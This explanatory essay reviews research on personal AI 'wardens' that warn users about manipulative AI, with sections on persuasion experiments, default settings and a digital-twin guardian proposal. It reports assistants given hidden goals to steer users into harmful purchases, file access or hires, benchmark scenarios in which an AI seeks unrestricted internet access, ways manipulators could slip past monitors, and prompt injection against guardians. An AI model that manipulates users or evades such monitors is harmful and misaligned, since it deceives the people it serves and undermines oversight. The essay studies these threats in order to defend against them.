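# Personal AI agents as protection against manipulative AI, and the power of default settings

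## AI manipulation, user-side agents and default effects

A user-side agent is an AI system that acts for the person using it, for example by screening messages or giving advice during a conversation. Such agents could protect people from other AI systems that write scams and spam or steer people towards choices that serve somebody else. How much protection a whole population gets depends on how well the agents work and how many people have one running. That number depends in turn on the default setting, the one that applies if the user does nothing.

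During November 2025, a 68-year-old man in Singapore put about $40,000 into an "AI Robot" investment product, AsiaOne reported in *Elderly man loses $70k to fake 'AI Robot' investment scheme* (2026). His projected returns surged, but he had trouble withdrawing money. Under pressure to keep investing, he tried to borrow from his son, who told him it was a scam, but he still lost $70,000.

AI was the bait in that case, but it can also converse with the victim. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of the Southeast Asian compounds that run "romance-baiting" scams. Operators there spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance by text, then introduce a fake trading platform, let the victim withdraw some small winnings, press for larger sums and invent fees when the victim tries to leave. In one division of about 300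 people, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust, which is mostly typing. The researchers then had 22 volunteers text for a week with two partners, one a human operator and the other an AI model posing as a human. Volunteers complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human's. The sample was small, but few other experiments have run for so long with participants who did not know they were talking to a machine.

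A second AI on the victim's phone, working only for him, could see the whole conversation, including the turn from friendly talk to a trading platform and the failed withdrawal. Researchers have already tested this kind of model, called a warden, which watches a conversation between a person and an AI and privately warns the person. To help the man in Singapore, a warden would have to recognise the fraud and then persuade him of it, which his own son could not do. It would also have to be on his phone already, and a man who trusts an investment has little reason to look for software that might warn him about it.

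### What a filter would have to recognise

Spam, scams, manipulation and persuasion overlap, but they set a filter very different tasks.

Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging. A filter can catch much of it without analyzing its meaning, by checking the sender's reputation and whether the same text appears in thousands of inboxes. AI makes the second check less effective because a model can write a different message to each recipient.

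A scam uses lies to obtain money, passwords or access. To catch one, a filter has to recognise something false, such as an invented identity or a fake trading site. This is hard to do early in a romance-baiting scam because the conversation is friendly for most of its length. Gressel and colleagues ran such dialogues through three widely used safety filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the filters flagged none of them. Those filters look for hateful, violent or otherwise openly harmful text, and the dialogues contained none. A better filter would have to follow the relationship over weeks and recognise where it was heading.

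Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It says rational persuasion has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation deliberately undermines honesty, transparency and autonomy. Neither definition can be reduced to a list of forbidden tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that making someone feel guilty about a choice they prefer looks manipulative, but perhaps is not if the choice is seriously immoral. So a filter for manipulation would need some idea of the speaker's purpose and the user's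 own interests, and it may not be able to infer either from the text alone.

A user-side agent has no reason to block honest persuasion. It could still check the facts or supply arguments the speaker left out, but if it suppressed every message likely to change its user's mind, it would itself be manipulating the user.

### How far AI systems can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who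 chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

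The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. An AI slowed to human speed and message length did no better than debaters who had trained against it. At full speed, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Listeners' sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false, and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion. This is fairly encouraging for user-side agents, because a machine could feasibly check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, which a person could not do.

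The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That matters a great deal for elections but less for fraud, where the victim has to stay convinced only until the money is transferred.

Those experiments measured persuasion with an assigned side. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested assistants with a hidden goal. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI assistants and gave them hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One assistant tried to serve the user. Another had a secret instruction to push a harmful option. The third had the same instruction plus manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

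In the purchase scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in about 62% of cases with the secretly instructed assistant and 60% with the one that also had the tactics. The rate for the honest assistant is 35.8% in the paper's abstract but 28.3% in its results, so the hidden goal added between 26 and 33 percentage points. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42% for both manipulative assistants and 13% for the honest one. Most participants rated the manipulative assistants as helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13% of participants with the secretly instructed assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics.

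The choices were hypothetical, so the percentages should not be read as rates of real harm. The more useful result is that the assistant given a hidden goal and a set of manipulation tactics was about as effective as the one given only the hidden goal, though more people noticed the manipulation. A filter trained to spot guilt trips and false urgency would therefore catch the assistant given the tactics but could well miss the other.

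Exposing hidden AI influence may not solve most of the problem, because open persuasion can be more effective. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up on its own. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

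The result means that an agent could expose every covert campaign its user met without reducing the larger influence of open persuasion. The comparison does not show that openness itself makes an argument stronger, because the open chatbot had a whole conversation about its subject, while the covert one had to wait for the subject to come up. The researchers also probably measured the effect of the open conversation soon afterward.

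Experiments with warnings support the same conclusion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss policy with a persuasive chatbot. Without a label, the chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent AI label, the shift was 13.1 points, which is unsurprising because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a similar reduction of 48% among 3,208 Americans, using only a short general notice that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may select their facts. On conspiracy beliefs, however, the experiments in *Just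 the Facts* (2026) detected no loss of effect when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. The effect did depend on whether the AI could use facts and counterarguments.

Warnings remove about half of the influence in some settings and hardly any in others. If people still change their minds because the evidence is good, an agent should not try to stop them. But listeners in the debater experiments were poor at telling true claims from false ones, so some of the influence that remains after a warning is likely to leave people with misplaced beliefs, which only checking the claims would correct.

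A fair objection to the whole literature is that researchers pay people to sit through these conversations. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is the hard part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which makes it cheaper, but not dramatically so. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for large effects outside studies and found no evidence of them. The objection seems strong for mass politics. It is weaker for scams, because a scammer needs only the few people who answer and drops the rest early, and weaker still for assistants that people choose to consult.

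### Three places to put protection

Protection against manipulative AI can operate on the user's side, on the platform, or in the network between them. These positions differ in what the protector can observe and whom it serves.

A platform, such as a social network or a messaging service, can see patterns across millions of accounts. It can notice one sender opening the same conversation with ten thousand strangers and delete the account. But it cannot see what happens on other services, and the scammers whom Gressel and colleagues studied move promising targets to encrypted apps early on, partly to escape the platform's safeguards. The platform may also have interests of its own. A platform agent is an AI assistant controlled by a company that has a stake in what the user sees or buys. Such an agent could become like the hidden-goal assistants in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues.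 If it did, users who asked the platform for protection would be asking the company that was manipulating them.

An internet provider, phone company or mail server can block connections to known fraudulent sites or senders at the network level. One decision protects every customer, including those who have never thought about fraud. But encryption usually hides the content from the provider, so it has to judge by addresses and traffic. It can block a fake trading site once somebody has reported it, but it can't detect that a customer's new friend has started talking about money.

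A user-side agent can in principle access whatever the user sees, in every app and after decryption, as well as context, such as that the user is 68 and about to transfer his savings. This access is a serious intrusion if the data goes elsewhere, which is a reason to use an on-device model, an AI model that runs on the user's own phone or computer so that the data need not leave it. The obvious weakness is that somebody has to install and enable the agent on each device.

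### The default effect

Protections differ in who turns them on. An opt-in protection stays off until the user turns it on, while an opt-out protection runs until the user turns it off. A prompted choice requires the user to answer yes or no before continuing, sometimes with one answer already selected. A locked default is a protective setting that the user cannot change without someone else's permission, such as a parent's.

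People tend to keep whatever setting applies if they do nothing, which is called the default effect. Opt-in and opt-out can therefore lead to different results, even though both offer the same options and switching takes only a few clicks. Psychologists usually give three explanations. First, changing a setting takes time and a decision, and both are easy to postpone. Second, people take the default as an implied recommendation from whoever set it. Third, people use the default as a reference point and judge the alternatives by what they would give up. Losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size, so leaving the default feels like a net loss.

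In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the classic field study of defaults, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea examined a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan in April 1998. Anyone could decline. Employees hired during the year before had to sign up themselves. By mid-1999, 86% of the automatically enrolled group were in the plan, compared with 49% of the earlier hires, who had had at least as long to join. Both groups were offered the same plan with the same employer contribution.

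Many of the new employees also kept the company's default savings rate of 3% of pay and its default fund, a very cautious one, although hardly anyone hired earlier had picked that combination. Some of them would presumably have saved more without the default. A default can keep people at a mediocre setting as effectively as it moves them to a decent one. A weak scam filter could have the same effect if it leaves users feeling they have dealt with the problem.

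Pensions are a famous case partly because the effect was so large. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 default studies with 73,675 participants in a meta-analysis published in 2019. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Roughly, if half of a group would choose an option without a default, about three quarters would choose it with one. Results varied widely. Most studies found a positive effect, several found no statistically significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Effects were larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and larger where people read the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. The last finding matters for protective software because users who distrust the company that chose a setting will give little weight to the implied recommendation, and may keep the setting mainly because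 changing it takes effort.

The average of 0.68 is probably too high, because journals prefer studies that find an effect, and so published results tend to overstate effects. In a 2022 paper, Maximilian Maier and colleagues re-analysed a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented that leave every option open. Correcting for publication bias cut the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. Defaults made up only part of that collection and are among the stronger nudges, so the correction does not transfer to them directly. Still, 0.68 is a poor basis for predicting the effect of a particular setting. Records of what whole populations did under a given default, like the company's enrolment figures, are better evidence, as long as the best-known case is not treated as typical.

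### Coverage and effectiveness

Two quantities make it possible to compare a strong tool that few people use with a weak one that nearly everyone has. Coverage is the share of people for whom a protection is actually running. Effectiveness is the share of harm that it prevents among those people. If everyone faces the same risk, then

share of harm prevented = coverage × effectiveness

Suppose that each of N people would lose an amount h without protection, for a total of N × h. If protection runs for a fraction c of them and prevents a fraction e of their losses, it saves c × N × e × h, which is a fraction c × e of the total. Risk does not fall evenly, however, and the formula overstates the benefit where the people most at risk are also the least likely to have protection.

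An opt-in agent that stops 90% of its users' losses would prevent 4.5% of all losses if 5% of people installed it. A filter that stops only 30% of losses but runs by default for 90% of people would prevent 27%, six times as much. At that coverage, the filter would need to stop only 5% of its users' losses to match the agent. The difference is smaller with the pension figures, where coverage rose from 49% to 86%. With that increase, the default version of a tool could be about two fifths less effective than the opt-in version and still do as much good.

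In a disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, showing people the chatbot's instructions removed about half of its influence. That result can stand in for a measurement of how effective a personal agent would be. An equally effective agent would remove about 5% of such influence across the population if it ran for 10% of users, and about 45% if it ran for 90%.

That calculation assumes that effectiveness stays constant as coverage rises, but there are reasons to expect it to fall. People who install a protection themselves are likely to heed it more than people who find it already running. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that a disclosure may lose force as users get used to it. Attackers also have much more reason to design around a tool if 90% of their targets use it than if 5% do.

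False alarms, which are warnings about something harmless, can also reduce coverage. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is a scam, and an agent catches every scam but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. Its user will see about ten false alarms for each correct warning. Many people would switch such an agent off, which an opt-out setting allows them to do.

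## Two experiments with a second AI that warns the user

Two experiments measured how well a second AI can protect people talking to a manipulative one. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026) gave people a warden, an AI that could warn them while another AI tried to steer them into bad decisions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami et al., 2026) tested an interface that labels manipulative messages as they arrive. Both kinds of warning worked well, but the warden had to judge from the conversation alone whether anything was wrong, while DISARM received the manipulator's plan.

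### What the warden sees and does

In each round of a conversation, the AI assistant sends the user a message. The warden then reads the conversation so far and either sends the user a private note or stays silent. The user replies only after that, so a warning arrives before the user has agreed to anything. The assistant never sees the notes.

The warden can't see the assistant's private reasoning, and neither could an independent program watching another company's chatbot. Wachowiak and colleagues used an ordinary commercial model without special training. They told it to step in when it saw signs such as false urgency, appeals to guilt, suspicious claims or pressure that grew after the user resisted. They also told it to keep quiet about routine requests and suspicions it had no evidence for. Each note gives a risk level, medium or high, and a warning of two or three sentences with one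 concrete action. In a conversation about building a website, for instance, the warden pointed out that the assistant had asked for access to all the user's personal files, which the job did not require.

The warden can only advise. In AI control, a field that designs safeguards against AI systems that may work against their users, a monitor can often block an action. Wachowiak and colleagues left out that power so that the user would keep the final decision. That seems right for manipulation, which can be hard to tell from honest persuasion. If the warden wrongly flags an honest message, the user can still read the message and ignore the note, whereas a filter would have deleted it. But a user may dismiss a correct note too, just as the man in Singapore did not believe even his son, and then the warden offers no protection.

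### The user study

Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 120 people online, with an average age of about 30, and had each of them make four decisions with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant had a hidden goal in two of the four, picked at random, and helped honestly in the other two so that participants would not learn to distrust it. Some participants had a warden for all four conversations and the rest had none. The manipulative assistant ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden on the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

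Without a warden, 65.4% of participants' choices were the ones the manipulative assistant promoted, compared with 30.4% with a warden. This 35-point drop is a relative reduction of about 54%, close to the reduction Rauchfleisch and Jungherr achieved by showing people a chatbot's instructions.

| Decision | The assistant's hidden goal | Drop in its success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in one of three simulated funds | Sell a worse fund that pays the broker a high fee | 45 points |
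| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Get access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points |
| Choosing a strategy to present to a board | Push the bold option, which the data suggest is worse | 38 points |
| Hiring one of two candidates | Get the weaker candidate hired | 19 points (not statistically significant) |

The hiring result could be due to chance. Each decision came up in about 60 manipulative conversations, roughly 30 with a warden and 30 without, and a sample that small can easily miss an effect of 19 points. The warden may also have been worse at this task. It can calculate a fund's expected return, and a request for somebody's whole home directory is plainly excessive. Two job candidates are harder to compare because each has real strengths, and a consultant who favours the weaker one can support that choice with true statements.

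The 65.4% includes participants who would have chosen badly without any pressure from the AI. The experiment had no group that decided alone, so the share of people whom the AI manipulated is unknown. Comparing people with and without a warden avoids this problem, since those bad choices would occur in both groups.

The researchers also tested whether the assistant did better when it had information about the participant. In one of each participant's two manipulative conversations, it received their personality test scores and their answers to questions about programming, chatbots and investing. This made no significant difference, but the estimates ranged from 19 points worse in hiring to 20 points better in the board pitch, so the study was too small to show whether the information helped.

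### Weaker wardens and stronger manipulators

Experiments with people are expensive, so Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a third language model played the user. They published the 14 scenarios as a benchmark called COAX-Bench. In one, a sales representative is selling a charity a subscription it doesn't need. In another, an AI asks its operator for unrestricted internet access.

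The main comparison used 9,408 of those conversations and seven families of models. The researchers took three models from each family, and always used the strongest as the manipulator and the weakest as the simulated user. Manipulators reached their goal in 34.7% of conversations without a warden and in 12.3% with one.

The researchers then split the results by the warden's strength. Manipulators succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden as weak as the simulated user, 12.8% against one of middling strength and 10.8% against one as strong as the manipulator. The weakest wardens provided nearly nine tenths as much protection as the strongest.

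This is encouraging for on-device models, which have to be small. In a separate comparison of weak wardens from different families, Gemma 3 4B, which can run on an ordinary laptop, was one of the two that best combined protection with few false alarms. It makes sense that a weak model can do this job, because a warden only has to notice that something is wrong and say why, not win the argument. The explanation seems to matter. In a smaller test, the manipulators' success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only signal a risk.

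The experiment does not show that weak wardens can keep up with ever stronger AI. The manipulator's general instructions did not mention a warden, and it could not see the notes, so it had little reason to disguise what it was doing. Scammers facing a widely used warden could first try their messages on the same small model and keep the ones that passed. The experiment also covers only the gaps between models available in the spring of 2026, so it can't show what happens as the gap widens.

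A stronger manipulator might not need recognisable tactics, like the assistant with only a hidden goal in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. Tactics are much of what the warden's instructions tell it to look for, so it would have much less to find if an AI never applied pressure and simply chose which true facts to mention.

Wachowiak and colleagues also found that the models simulating users followed the warden's advice against a manipulator extremely closely, and in most scenarios more closely than people did. The simulations are useful for comparing wardens, but the user study is the better guide to how much a warden would help a person.

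### The cost of false alarms

Wardens also interfere with honest help. When the assistant in the user study had no hidden goal, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often than those without one.

The harm was clearest in two of the four decisions. In hiring, the warden tended to mistake a discussion of the candidates' trade-offs for steering. In one note, it warned that the assistant had raised doubts about a candidate just after the user expressed a preference, but a good adviser would do the same if the user were about to hire the wrong person. In the investment task, some participants already leaned towards avoiding the worst case, although their goal was to earn as much as possible. The warden encouraged this caution and treated an honest broker's interest in expected returns as possible manipulation.

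It is less clear that the warden did harm in the other two decisions. People who refused a coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to upload the files it needed, which is arguably what a careful person should do. In the board pitch, the warden moved people towards the better option. So the 8.6-point average combines real mistakes, some sensible caution and one benefit.

Whether a warden is worth having depends on how often its user meets manipulation. Let p be the share of conversations that are manipulative. The warden prevents 35.0 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and spoils 8.6 good ones in every 100 honest conversations. If both kinds of error cost the same, it breaks even when

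p × 35.0 = (1 − p) × 8.6

p = 8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 0.20

The warden therefore does more good than harm only if at least about one conversation in five is manipulative. In the experiment, half of them were. In the simulations, the warden reduced manipulators' success by 22.3 points and honest assistants' success by 14.8, so the break-even point is higher, at about 40%. Few people can be dealing with manipulative AI that often.

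The assumption of equal costs is the easiest to challenge. Hiring the second-best candidate because of a false alarm is a smaller loss than sending one's savings to a fraudster. If a manipulated decision costs k times as much as a spoiled good one, the break-even share becomes

p = 8.6 / (35.0 × k + 8.6)

This is 2.4% with k = 10 and about 0.25%, or one conversation in 400, with k = 100. A warden could be well worth having against fraud even if it would be a nuisance in everyday shopping.

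The calculation also assumes that the warden's two effects stay the same however rare manipulation is, which is probably wrong. Somebody who had seen fifty false alarms in a row would take the next alert less seriously, which would reduce both the harm and the benefit. The calculation leaves out the time spent reading notes, too. The figure of 8.6 points is rough because it comes from only about 240 honest conversations. If the true harm were 4 points, the break-even share would be 10%, and if it were 15 points, the share would be 30%.

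A more selective warden would change the result considerably. If it prevented only 25 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations but spoiled just one good decision per 100 honest ones, it would break even when 1/26, or about 4%, of conversations were manipulative, despite being less protective. This may be possible, because in the simulations the warden issued more than twice as many high-risk notes in manipulative conversations as in honest ones, while medium-risk notes were more common in the honest ones. Dropping the medium-risk notes would remove many false alarms, although Wachowiak and colleagues did not test how that would affect people's decisions.

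Even a selective warden could do more harm than good if manipulation is rare. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is manipulative, and spoiling an honest conversation is as harmful as allowing a bad decision. A warden that still prevented all 35 bad decisions would then do net harm if it spoiled more than about one honest conversation in 2,850. It would be easier to run the warden only where manipulation is common or very harmful, for example when a stranger starts talking about money.

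### DISARM, which knew the manipulator's plan

Smith and colleagues tested how much it helps to tell people exactly which tactic an AI is using and why. Their 488 American participants first rated how true several statements were, from 0 to 100. Each then chose a topic on which they had given a low rating and discussed it with an AI in seven to ten messages. The AI had secret instructions to push them towards a harmful view. It might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The control group of 250 people used an ordinary chat window, and the other 238 had DISARM.

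DISARM interrupts the conversation once, after the AI's third reply, to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on it offers three features:

- A tag under each manipulative reply says whether the pressure is emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply reveals the specific tactic and the hidden aim it may serve.
- Highlighting marks the words in which the tactic appears.
- A summary in the style of a nutrition label counts the manipulative replies, tactics and aims across the whole conversation.

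An earlier version also had a permanent side panel that listed every tactic used so far. In a pilot, the 12 participants rarely used it and said the amount of information was overwhelming. They engaged much more with the tags, which they could read without clicking. Smith and colleagues removed the panel and put the summary in a corner of the screen, where it stays closed until the user opens it. Participants also lost interest in the explanations when the manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the manipulation subtler for the main study.

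Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the manipulative AI's aim in the control group and 3.3 points with DISARM, a 78% reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 16 points, so the effect is well established for this setting. People with DISARM also thought the manipulative AI was less ethical and less likely to mean well than the control group did.

Even so, most of them never confronted the AI. Of all the messages they sent, including the few before the first warning, about 40% showed no resistance and fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives. Their intention to act on the advice fell, but less than their trust in the AI did. The study recorded what people believed just after the conversation, not what they later did, so the 78% figure does not show what share of bad decisions DISARM would prevent.

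A bigger reason not to apply the figure to real protective software is that DISARM did not have to detect manipulation, because it was given information that no scammer would provide. Before each reply, the manipulative AI wrote down which tactic and which hidden aim it was going to use, if any, and DISARM showed the user that plan. Smith and colleagues call this an oracle design and chose it to measure the effect of exposing manipulation separately from the accuracy of a detector.

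The researchers tried to build a detector that used only the text, but it failed. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was only between 0.01 and 0.11. Even the two researchers, who knew the list of 17 tactics, struggled to agree on which one they were looking at, which suggests that the labels are part of the problem and that a better model may not help much.

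The warden study makes this failure look less serious, because a warden can give useful advice without naming the right tactic. For example, telling an investor to stick with the fund that has the higher expected return is useful whether the pressure was emotional or cognitive. DISARM's result is best taken as an estimate of what its warnings could achieve if detection were perfect. That estimate also leaves out false alarms, because nobody in the study talked to an honest assistant.

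*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that had to detect manipulation on its own. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a partly fixed script. The script called for one of five kinds of manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a brand, at 10 of its 28 turns. A separate model read each turn, and in some groups a cartoon dog barked when the model detected manipulation. Participants followed the manipulative suggestions 71.7% of the time without help and 53.7% of the time with warnings they could dismiss.

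That is a reduction of a quarter, much less than DISARM's 78%. Imperfect detection may be part of the explanation. AI Watchdog's monitor missed slightly more than one of the ten manipulative turns and raised about four false alerts over the 18 clean ones, although the researchers had picked the best of nine models. But one study measured choices and the other measured beliefs, and AI Watchdog had only 30 people in each group.

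The study also tested whether stronger warnings work better. One group had to type a reply to each warning before continuing, and they followed the manipulative suggestions 63.0% of the time. This rate was not significantly different from that of the unprotected group or the group that could dismiss the warnings. The sample was too small to show that forcing users to stop and think is useless, but the result gives designers no reason to add a step that annoys users.

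### Whether a warning makes people feel too safe

Smith and colleagues worry that their own tool could keep people talking to an AI they ought to leave, because seeing every tactic labelled may make them feel in control. They call this a "protective honeypot". Their experiment could not test it because every participant had to send at least seven messages.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about a related problem in people's everyday use of chatbots. In the study, 45 people received a browser extension that checked their conversations with ChatGPT or Claude for invented facts, overconfidence, flattery and other faults. By default, the extension used a model from a different company than the chatbot's. It recorded its results without showing them in the first week, then displayed them under each reply in the second.

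Some users took the message "No issues detected" as a sign that a reply was correct. One said that it "makes me trust the information more", although it meant only that the checker had found none of the problems on its list. Participants also reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the second week than in the first. This is consistent with people leaving the checking to the software, but the study had no control group, so they may just have been doing different things that week. A scam that a user-side agent missed could do more damage than it would with no agent, because the user would take the lack of a warning as approval.

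### Choosing the tool, keeping it on and heeding it

The warden study and DISARM both gave the tool to paid participants. They therefore measured how well it worked for people who already had it running, and cannot show how many people would choose to use it.

Of the people who filled in Elangovan and colleagues' survey, 134 met the requirements, which included agreeing to install the extension. Only 45 installed it, set it up correctly and finished both weeks, although they could earn about $100. Some of the others may have dropped out for reasons unrelated to the software. Still, a free tool that doesn't pay its users would presumably attract fewer people and lose a larger share of them.

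Even those who stayed did not change their behaviour much. All but one said the extension had made them more aware of possible harms, and they found about two thirds of the warnings they rated helpful. But when the checker flagged a reply, they asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot 10.8% of the time if they could see the warning and 8.7% of the time in the week when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants may have checked some claims elsewhere, which the extension could not record.

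Nobody has yet followed users of a warden for months. The nearest comparison is software that people install to restrain themselves. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) analysed the logs of more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a program that makes it harder to waste time online. Users typically began with demanding settings and moved to easier ones over time. Instead of saving the easy setting, many kept telling the program to ask them again on their next visit, apparently because they expected to be stricter soon. People might keep using a warden for longer, since it isn't designed to annoy them as HabitLab is. But a warden that often interrupted for no good reason would annoy them too, and HabitLab's users had chosen to install it.

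Users can also leave a warning system running and stop paying attention to it. Psychologists call this habituation, a weaker response to something after repeated exposure. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a review, describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people's response to a security warning weakened the second time they saw it and kept weakening with each repetition. People who have learned to ignore warnings in one program can also come to ignore similar ones elsewhere. A warden might therefore start at a disadvantage because its user has already dismissed many other warnings.

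Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, studied how people respond to warnings over a longer period. In one experiment, they tracked people's brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to warnings partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. In a second experiment, people installed apps on their own phones for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded these warnings substantially less as the weeks went on. The decline was much slower in a group whose warnings kept changing appearance, for example by turning red or jiggling.

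Some warnings do work. *Alice in Warningland*, a study of more than 25 million real warnings in web browsers, found that users went ahead in only a tenth of cases when Firefox warned them of malware or phishing (the use of fake messages or sites to steal passwords), and in a quarter of cases when Chrome did. But they ignored 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about the security of a site's connection, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013). The article quotes the researchers' suggestion that the browser might be annoying people with invalid warnings. If they were right, the accuracy of warnings matters as much as how often they are repeated.

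A conversational warden would have trouble being accurate enough to keep people attentive. The monitor tested by Poonsiriwong and colleagues raised a false alert on more than a fifth of clean turns. At that rate, someone who exchanged ten harmless messages a day with a chatbot would see over 800 false alerts a year. Changing how the alerts look would slow the loss of attention, but they would still be false. Because attention recovers after a break from warnings, a warden that interrupted a few times a year might protect its user better than one that caught more manipulation but interrupted every day.

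## Proposals for a personal guardian AI

The wardens in those experiments could see only the conversation, so they did not know whether their user was rich, tired, or had promised a relative never to invest online again. Two proposals, both still plans rather than products, would give a protective AI that kind of knowledge. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026), an independent writer on AI, describes a model trained to think like one particular person, which would read that person's messages on their behalf. *Design Sketches: Angels-on-the-Shoulder* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI, describes a helper that works across email, chat and documents and steps in when its user is about to make a mistake.

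### A model of one person

Gwern tried to call a great-aunt and kept finding her voicemail full. Her daughter explained that this was deliberate. There were so many phone scams that the great-aunt no longer trusted herself to answer, so the daughter screened everything for her. Gwern expects to need the same kind of help within a few years, once AI writes the scams.

In the essay, a "digital twin" does the daughter's job. It is a language model trained on one person's emails, chat logs and past sessions until it can predict what that person would say and prefer. Much of the essay is about productivity. The twin would spend most of its time directing other AI agents that do its owner's work, but it would also screen all incoming messages. Gwern is especially worried about attacks too elaborate for a person to see through, such as a set of fake articles, accounts and documents that seem to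 confirm one another.

A guardian that reads hostile messages is an obvious target for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Gwern thinks general assistants are vulnerable to this because they have to serve anybody with any request, so almost any instruction could be legitimate for some user. If a line in an email says to send a list of passwords to an address in Russia, a general assistant lacks the information about its user that would show the request to be absurd. A twin would have that information if its owner had no contacts in Russia and never emailed passwords. It should then treat the line as part of the email's content, as a person reads a phishing message without obeying it. If it was unsure, it could ask its owner.

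Gwern calls this speculation. It seems plausible for crude attacks but weaker against an attacker who has studied the owner. The twin has no reason to object to a request that fits the owner's habits, such as a forged invoice in the usual builder's name for the usual amount.

The twin would also keep learning. Companies usually freeze a model after training it, so a correction made in one conversation doesn't change the model, and an attack that worked once can work again. Gwern would keep training the twin for as long as its owner used it, with a method called dynamic evaluation. The model predicts each new piece of text, such as the owner's reply to an email, then adjusts its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to make the real text more likely. Training on new material can erase old skills, so Gwern would mix in a small amount of older or general text, which might add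 only 5% to the cost.

The twin would learn little from its owner's ordinary days, because people mostly do predictable things. So it would also ask its owner the questions whose answers it could least predict. It could find these by running several slightly different copies of itself and asking about whatever they disagree on. Gwern expects the twin to ask many questions at first, and later only a few hard ones a day.

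All this makes a twin expensive. By Gwern's rule of thumb, the training step needs about twice as much computation as running the model, so a twin that never stops learning costs three times as much as a frozen one. Gwern estimates that three copies would cost more than six times as much, and training all three at the full price would raise that to nine times. A smaller model might be enough, though, and Gwern cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance about threefold a year. At that rate, two years of progress would offset a ninefold increase. For now, Gwern advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month, because saving money too early would produce something too weak to be useful.

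### A helper that watches what its user is about to do

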